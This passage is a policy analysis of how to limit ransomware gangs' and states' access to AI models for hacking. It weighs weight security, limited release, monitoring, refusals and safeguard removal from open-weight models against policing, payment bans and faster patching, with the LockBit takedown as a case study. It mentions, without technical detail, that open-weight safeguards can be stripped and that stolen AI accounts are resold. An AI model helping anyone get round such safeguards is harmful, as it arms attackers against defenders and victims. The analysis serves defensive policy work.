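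Controlling who runs a model is hard. Kimi K3 needs about 20 data-center chips, so checking customers who rent several servers might catch a group that runs its own copy. The group could instead use GLM-5.3 Flash, which fits on a powerful home machine, or pay a hosting company per request to run a model for it. Requiring hosting companies to check their customers would stop some of this use, but a company in another country could ignore the requirement. There appear to be no public figures on how many criminals such checks turn away.

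Even government controls on chips don't stop all smuggling. Callahan cites reports that Moonshot obtained restricted Nvidia chips through Thailand. A gang would have less money for smuggling than Moonshot, but it would need far fewer chips.

### Do open-weight models make the other controls pointless?

Writing for Lawfare, a national security website, Uren argues that the debate over who should have access to Mythos is moot. His argument runs roughly as follows:

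1. Ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. The Ethiopian hacker could now get similar help from an open-weight model on his own computer.
2. Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.
3. Closed models' safeguards don't stop much either, because criminal hacking and legitimate testing look alike without more context.
4. Governments should therefore expect everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 and concentrate on better security. Keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

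Uren's argument has more support now than it did in June. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks within months, though it needs a rack of servers and can't yet run on a desktop computer. The software around a model can also make up for some of its weakness. According to SANS, researchers used a mid-tier open-weight model and several cooperating agents to find ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome.

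Delaying criminals' access to better models helps because defenders who get a model first can fix new flaws before criminals find them. Each new generation of closed models gives defenders another head start, as long as closed developers stay ahead.

The difficulty and cost of running a large model also hold criminals back. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that someone who wants to use a model on the scale of Mythos needs good tools and a lot of computing power as well as the weights. Running Kimi K3 all year costs about $420,000, three times the budget of the average ransomware brand outside the top ten.

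Limits on closed models may also slow open-weight ones. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at building exploits because Moonshot trained it partly on Claude's answers, which Anthropic filters to keep out advanced hacking. The claim that Moonshot used Claude this way is a U.S. official's allegation. If The Decoder's explanation is right, the delay was short, because K3.1 Pro was far better at building exploits three months later.

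Friction seems weaker in practice. It costs a rich group very little, and smaller groups can pay per request or share a supplier. Attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026 even though criminals had to use open-weight models or resold accounts. There might have been more attacks without the friction, but nobody has measured that. Delay is worth examining more closely because there are figures for how fast defenders work.

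### How much of the lag do defenders need?

If finding a flaw takes *f* days, writing a fix takes *p* and installing it takes *d*, defenders use up a share

(*f* + *p* + *d*) / *L*

of a head start of *L* days. The table assumes that defenders find and confirm a flaw within 30 days of getting a new model. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. The slower case uses the 90 days that finders conventionally allow before they publish a flaw. For installation, both cases use 45 days, the usual wait between releasing a fix and publishing the details.

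| | Average fix | Slow fix |
|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm | 30 days | 30 days |
| Write the fix | 14 days | 90 days |
| Install it | 45 days | 45 days |
| Total | 89 days | 165 days |
| Share of a 4-month lag | 73% | 135% |
| Share of a 7-month lag | 42% | 77% |

If the lag is only four months, defenders finish an average fix in time but finish a slow one about six weeks late. The head start with Mythos Preview was close to that, because GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated exploits by August, about four months after the partners got access. Moonshot's policy of keeping its models less capable than closed ones that have been public for at least three months would give defenders about 91 days, just enough for an average fix.

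That calculation covers only one flaw, but defenders have thousands to fix. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects by November 2, and the projects had released fixes for 629 of them (12%). VulnCheck gives a lower figure of 217 fixes because it counts only the entries marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list. Even by the higher count, most of the flaws were still open after seven months, the upper end of the lag range.

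The 12% figure probably understates how quickly defenders fix flaws. Many of the reports were recent, and some described flaws that weren't real or weren't serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received and rated six as minor. The figure also leaves out Anthropic's partners, whose fixes to their own software aren't public. Companies that used another Anthropic tool on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

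Volunteers can't work at that pace. Most of the people who fix security flaws in JavaScript software are unpaid, and the foundation that coordinates many of their reports stopped all security work from September 17 to October 6 (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). No emergency occurred during the break, but it lasted about a sixth of a four-month lag.

Users aren't safe during the 45 days for installation either. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so withholding the details protects users for less time than before. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to turn Firefox's fixes into a working exploit.

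Uren is therefore largely right about ordinary hacking with stolen passwords and known flaws, where an older model is good enough and a few months' delay changes little. He is wrong about new flaws that the software's owner can fix quickly. Volunteer projects would benefit more from extra people to write the fixes than from a longer head start.

### Would the ranking change for a state attacker?

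Against ransomware groups, weight security and limited release rank highest because they shut out almost everyone, and few gangs could afford to bypass them. Monitoring ranks next, especially when combined with identity checks for hacking work. Refusals in closed models are third because they cost little and stop careless users. Cloud checks, data removal and tamper resistance currently rank last. Data removal would rank much higher if every leading open-weight developer practiced it and independent tests showed a large effect.

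Weight security would outrank other controls by an even wider margin against a leading state than against criminals, and it would have to be much stronger. Level 3 protection isn't meant to stop such an attacker. A state can also use a stolen model secretly for years, while a gang would probably reveal the theft by demanding a ransom.

Limited release would still help against a state that relies on secret flaws, because defenders could fix them first. But an intelligence service could place an agent inside one of the partners, and each added partner would increase that risk. Identity checks and bans would be less effective against a service that can issue real passports and set up real companies. Refusals, data removal and tamper resistance would do almost nothing, since a state can hire specialists to retrain a model. Cloud checks wouldn't cover a state's own data centers.

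Many governments have far fewer resources than these. A poorer state with a few dozen hackers would use mostly the same open-weight models and commercial accounts as a large gang, so the ranking for ransomware groups would fit it better.

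## What can policing, payment rules and cyber defence add?

Police operations, rules on ransom payments and better security cut the money, trust and skilled people that a criminal group needs for all four routes to AI. They therefore work whichever model the group uses, unlike controls on the models themselves.

Policing, payment rules and cyber defence don't affect the four routes equally. The example ransomware group has $11.5 million a year to spend. If its ransoms and costs both fell by half, it would have about $5.7 million, less than the $6 million to $10 million it would need to train a model at the level of DeepSeek's V3, even with AI agents doing most of the research. But renting the chips to run Kimi K3 all year would take only about 7% of the $5.7 million. Losing people would hurt the group on the cheap routes too, because someone still has to install the model, correct the agent's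 mistakes and get a victim to pay.

### What happened to LockBit?

LockBit was responsible for 25% to 33% of ransomware attacks in 2023, according to Trend Micro. In February 2024 an international police operation called Cronos seized 34 of its servers and about 1,000 decryption keys, took over its leak site and gave victims a free decryption tool. In May the authorities named its developer, Khoroshev, and imposed sanctions on him. In Axios' *Dealing a lasting blow to a ransomware ring* (2025), an FBI official said the aim was to make LockBit "radioactive". Two large crime forums banned its operator, which made it harder for him to recruit.

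That December LockBit opened a new service that anyone could join for $777, without vetting. A hacker leaked its database in May 2025, and Gray, Manatova and colleagues used it in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* to assess how the business was doing. The database lists 75 users, and LockBit had labeled 62 of them "newbie", according to *Inside LockBit*. In just over four months, 18 victims paid about $2.5 million in total, 86% of it from one victim.

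The core group received about $466,000 of this, or $1.3 million a year. Khoroshev allegedly received roughly $21 million a year before. LockBit's operator said the leak exposed only an insignificant part of the business, so the true figure may be higher. But Chainalysis also found that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80% after the police operation. The damage lasted at least until the leaked records end, 14 months after the operation.

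Gray and colleagues also report that the share of victims who paid fell from 54% to 11.5%, but the 54% is doubtful. It comes from NCA figures that they read as 80 payments from 148 attacks. LockBit had listed 1,876 victims on its leak site, far more than 148, and the study also gives 80 as the number of affiliates who got paid. The NCA was probably counting affiliates rather than victims. If so, 54% of the affiliates who prepared an attack got paid before the operation, and 19% (10 of 54) did afterward. Even this comparison exaggerates the fall, because the new affiliates had only four months to get paid.

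### Do groups stop or just change their names?

Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, in *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, examined 29 actions against ransomware groups up to March 2024, including arrests, sanctions and seizures. Twelve of them came after the group had stopped or changed its name. Sanctions were especially late, with four out of five coming after that point. In the other 17 cases, eight groups continued, seven stopped and two took a new name.

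Taking down a leak site seems to have helped. Five of the eight groups that lost their sites stopped operating, compared with two of the nine that kept theirs. These numbers are too small to establish much, and the bigger police operations often included arrests. The study also tracks brands rather than people. For example, it counts Hive as stopped, although another group later used its code.

Cl0p, which probably has more money for AI than any other ransomware group, kept operating after police arrested six people linked to it in June 2021. The six were reportedly money launderers. Cl0p listed 66 victims before the arrests and 464 afterward, though over a longer period.

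Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small actions over a single large one. Operation Endgame, a series of international operations since 2024, is fairly close to this approach. It targets the suppliers whose malware gets ransomware attackers into networks. In June 2026, police and companies acted against 326 servers and restricted more than €41 million in cryptocurrency (Albanian Daily News, *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks*, 2026). In November, police seized another 235 servers (Otto, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, 2026).

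Police targeted StealC, a program that steals passwords, both times. They took down 102 of its servers in November, five months after the first seizures, so either its operators had rebuilt or police had missed much of it the first time. Endgame may still slow criminals' access to commercial AI, because criminals also use this kind of malware to steal AI accounts. Police are passing the recovered passwords to services that warn the victims.

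Counts of seized servers measure the effort behind an operation, not how many attacks it prevented. In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues suggest judging an operation by its severity, its reach, how long its effects last and what it signals to others. Endgame reaches many gangs at once, but StealC's return suggests some of its effects are short-lived. Cronos was much more severe but hit only one group.

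### Why do fewer victims pay?

A ransomware victim, like an AI developer facing a ransom demand, has reason to pay only if paying makes the loss it fears less likely. Good backups reduce the benefit of paying to recover encrypted files, since the victim can restore them itself. Paying is also less useful if criminals break their promises. During Operation Cronos, the NCA found that LockBit's servers held data stolen from victims who had paid, which gave later victims good reason to doubt that paying would keep their data from being published.

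Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that Chainalysis attributes the decline to police action, closer attention from regulators and better responses to attacks. It also mentions that some ransomware is so badly made that victims can decrypt their files for free, and that the market has split into many small groups. The split may discourage payment, because a new group has no record of keeping its word to victims who pay.

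Nobody has separated these causes convincingly. Police action can't explain all of the decline, because Coveware's figure was already down to 34% in mid-2023, before the operations against BlackCat and LockBit. The growth of attacks that only steal data probably explains some of it, because paying often doesn't help the victims of those attacks, even though backups don't help them either.

### Payment bans and reporting rules

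On December 3, 2026, the British government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, and put the ban into its National Security Bill (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The ban will also cover attacks that only steal data, and organizations that break it could be fined (Zorz, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, 2026). Medium and large organizations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days.

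An earlier, stricter plan would have required victims outside the banned sectors to tell officials before paying, so that the government could block payments that broke sanctions. The announcement omits this requirement, and victims will now have to disclose payments only after making them, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026).

The ban will probably cost ransomware groups little. British organizations made up 5.7% of the leak-site victims that Meurs and colleagues studied. If the ban covered a quarter of them, and that quarter would otherwise have paid as much as other victims, full compliance would cut ransoms by about 1.4%. The example group would lose $1.2 million a year, and its core would lose about $230,000. A similar ban in the United States, which has nearly half of all victims, would cost groups about eight times as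 much.

The payment ban may not change whom criminals attack either. Most attackers take whatever victims they can get, and the government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators the ban covers. Attackers therefore often won't know that a victim is barred from paying until they have done the damage.

Few other places have gone as far. North Carolina and Florida bar public bodies from paying ransoms, and since May 2025 Australia has required businesses with a turnover above A$3 million to report ransom payments within 72 hours. According to a RUSI report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), most governments have held back because industry objects and because a ban could punish victims twice and might not work. Reporting rules are easier to defend. They don't directly reduce criminals' income, but they give investigators the cryptocurrency addresses they need to start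 tracing payments.

### How fast can defenders patch?

By May 2025 attackers were exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days, and NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that AI would almost certainly shorten this further. Suppose organizations take *τ* days on average to install a fix, with the unpatched share shrinking exponentially, and attackers take *a* days to build a working exploit. The average organization is then exposed for

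*E* = *τ* · *e*^(−*a*/*τ*)

days. If *τ* is 20 days and attackers need a week, that is 14 days. If AI helps attackers do it in two days, exposure rises to 18 days. But if organizations also patch twice as fast, it falls to 8 days, which more than cancels out the attackers' gain.

The 20 days are an assumption, and the formula leaves out machines that nobody ever patches. Meurs told Computer Weekly that companies in trouble often don't know they still have a server running outdated software.

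An emergency in October 2026 tested how quickly defenders could act. On October 21 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word leaked early, and many feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

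By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This is mildly encouraging. Defenders found the flaws first, and some large sites had the staff to protect themselves while they patched. But five days is too short to rule out undetected break-ins, and a small business may not know its website uses PHP. Defenders also can't treat every serious flaw as an emergency if AI keeps finding thousands of them.

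Most attacks don't require such a race. The NCSC judged that good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. It doesn't see every attack, but this is strong evidence that ordinary defenses still work. The difficulty is getting organizations to adopt them. Britain is spending £90 million, or about £16 per business, to help its roughly 5.5 million small and medium-sized businesses use the NCSC's services.

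### Could success push criminals toward AI?

Lyne and MacColl argue that criminals innovate when their profits fall. If so, measures that cut ransom income could speed up their use of AI. Policing could also change which groups have a reason to invest in AI. Many groups now keep important work in-house to avoid the attention that large criminal platforms attract, according to Information Security Buzz. If this means they share less of the gain with affiliates, they would have more incentive to build AI tools.

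But falling profits also leave less money for innovation. After Cronos, LockBit recruited beginners, a cheap way to replace lost income without new technology. Commercial accounts and open-weight models cost so little that groups will probably adopt them even when profits are good, as Black Basta did with ChatGPT. The objection is most plausible for projects of moderate cost, such as writing good software to run agents, which a group might put off while profits are good.

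To test it, researchers could compare groups that police disrupted with similar groups that they left alone:

*D* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀),

where *A* is the share of the disrupted groups' attacks that show signs of AI, *B* is the same share for the other groups, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the police action. A clearly positive *D* would support the objection. If AI use rose equally in both, better and cheaper models would be the likelier cause. Police tend to pick groups with many victims, so the comparison groups would have to be of similar size. Leaked chats that showed leaders ordering AI tools because their income had fallen would be more direct evidence.

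No such study seems to exist. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 doesn't settle the question, because it followed both the June Endgame seizures and the August release of GLM-5.3.

### How do these measures compare with controls on models?

The table gives rough judgments, since nobody has published comparable costs.

| Measure | Main cost | Speed | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police action against a group | Long investigations | Slow to prepare, then quick | Police in several countries |
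| Seizing suppliers' servers | Repeated operations | Quick, but may need repeating within months | Police and technology companies |
| Payment ban | Falls on victims who can't recover alone | Slow, since it needs a law | Governments, ideally many together |
| Faster patching | Staff time and interruptions | Days for one flaw, years for good habits | Software makers and almost every organization |
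| Protecting model weights | High for each developer | Months or longer | A few AI companies |
| Monitoring and identity checks | Continuing, plus trouble for honest users | Days to weeks | AI companies that sell access |
| Removing hacking data | Some loss of useful ability | Affects only future models | Every leading open-weight developer |

Controls on models need far fewer people to cooperate, and a company can often introduce them without a new law. But one developer that releases a strong open-weight model can undo much of what the others achieve. Patching needs millions of organizations to act, but each one that does protects itself even if the rest do nothing. Software makers can reduce the number that have to act by installing updates automatically, which would help small businesses most.
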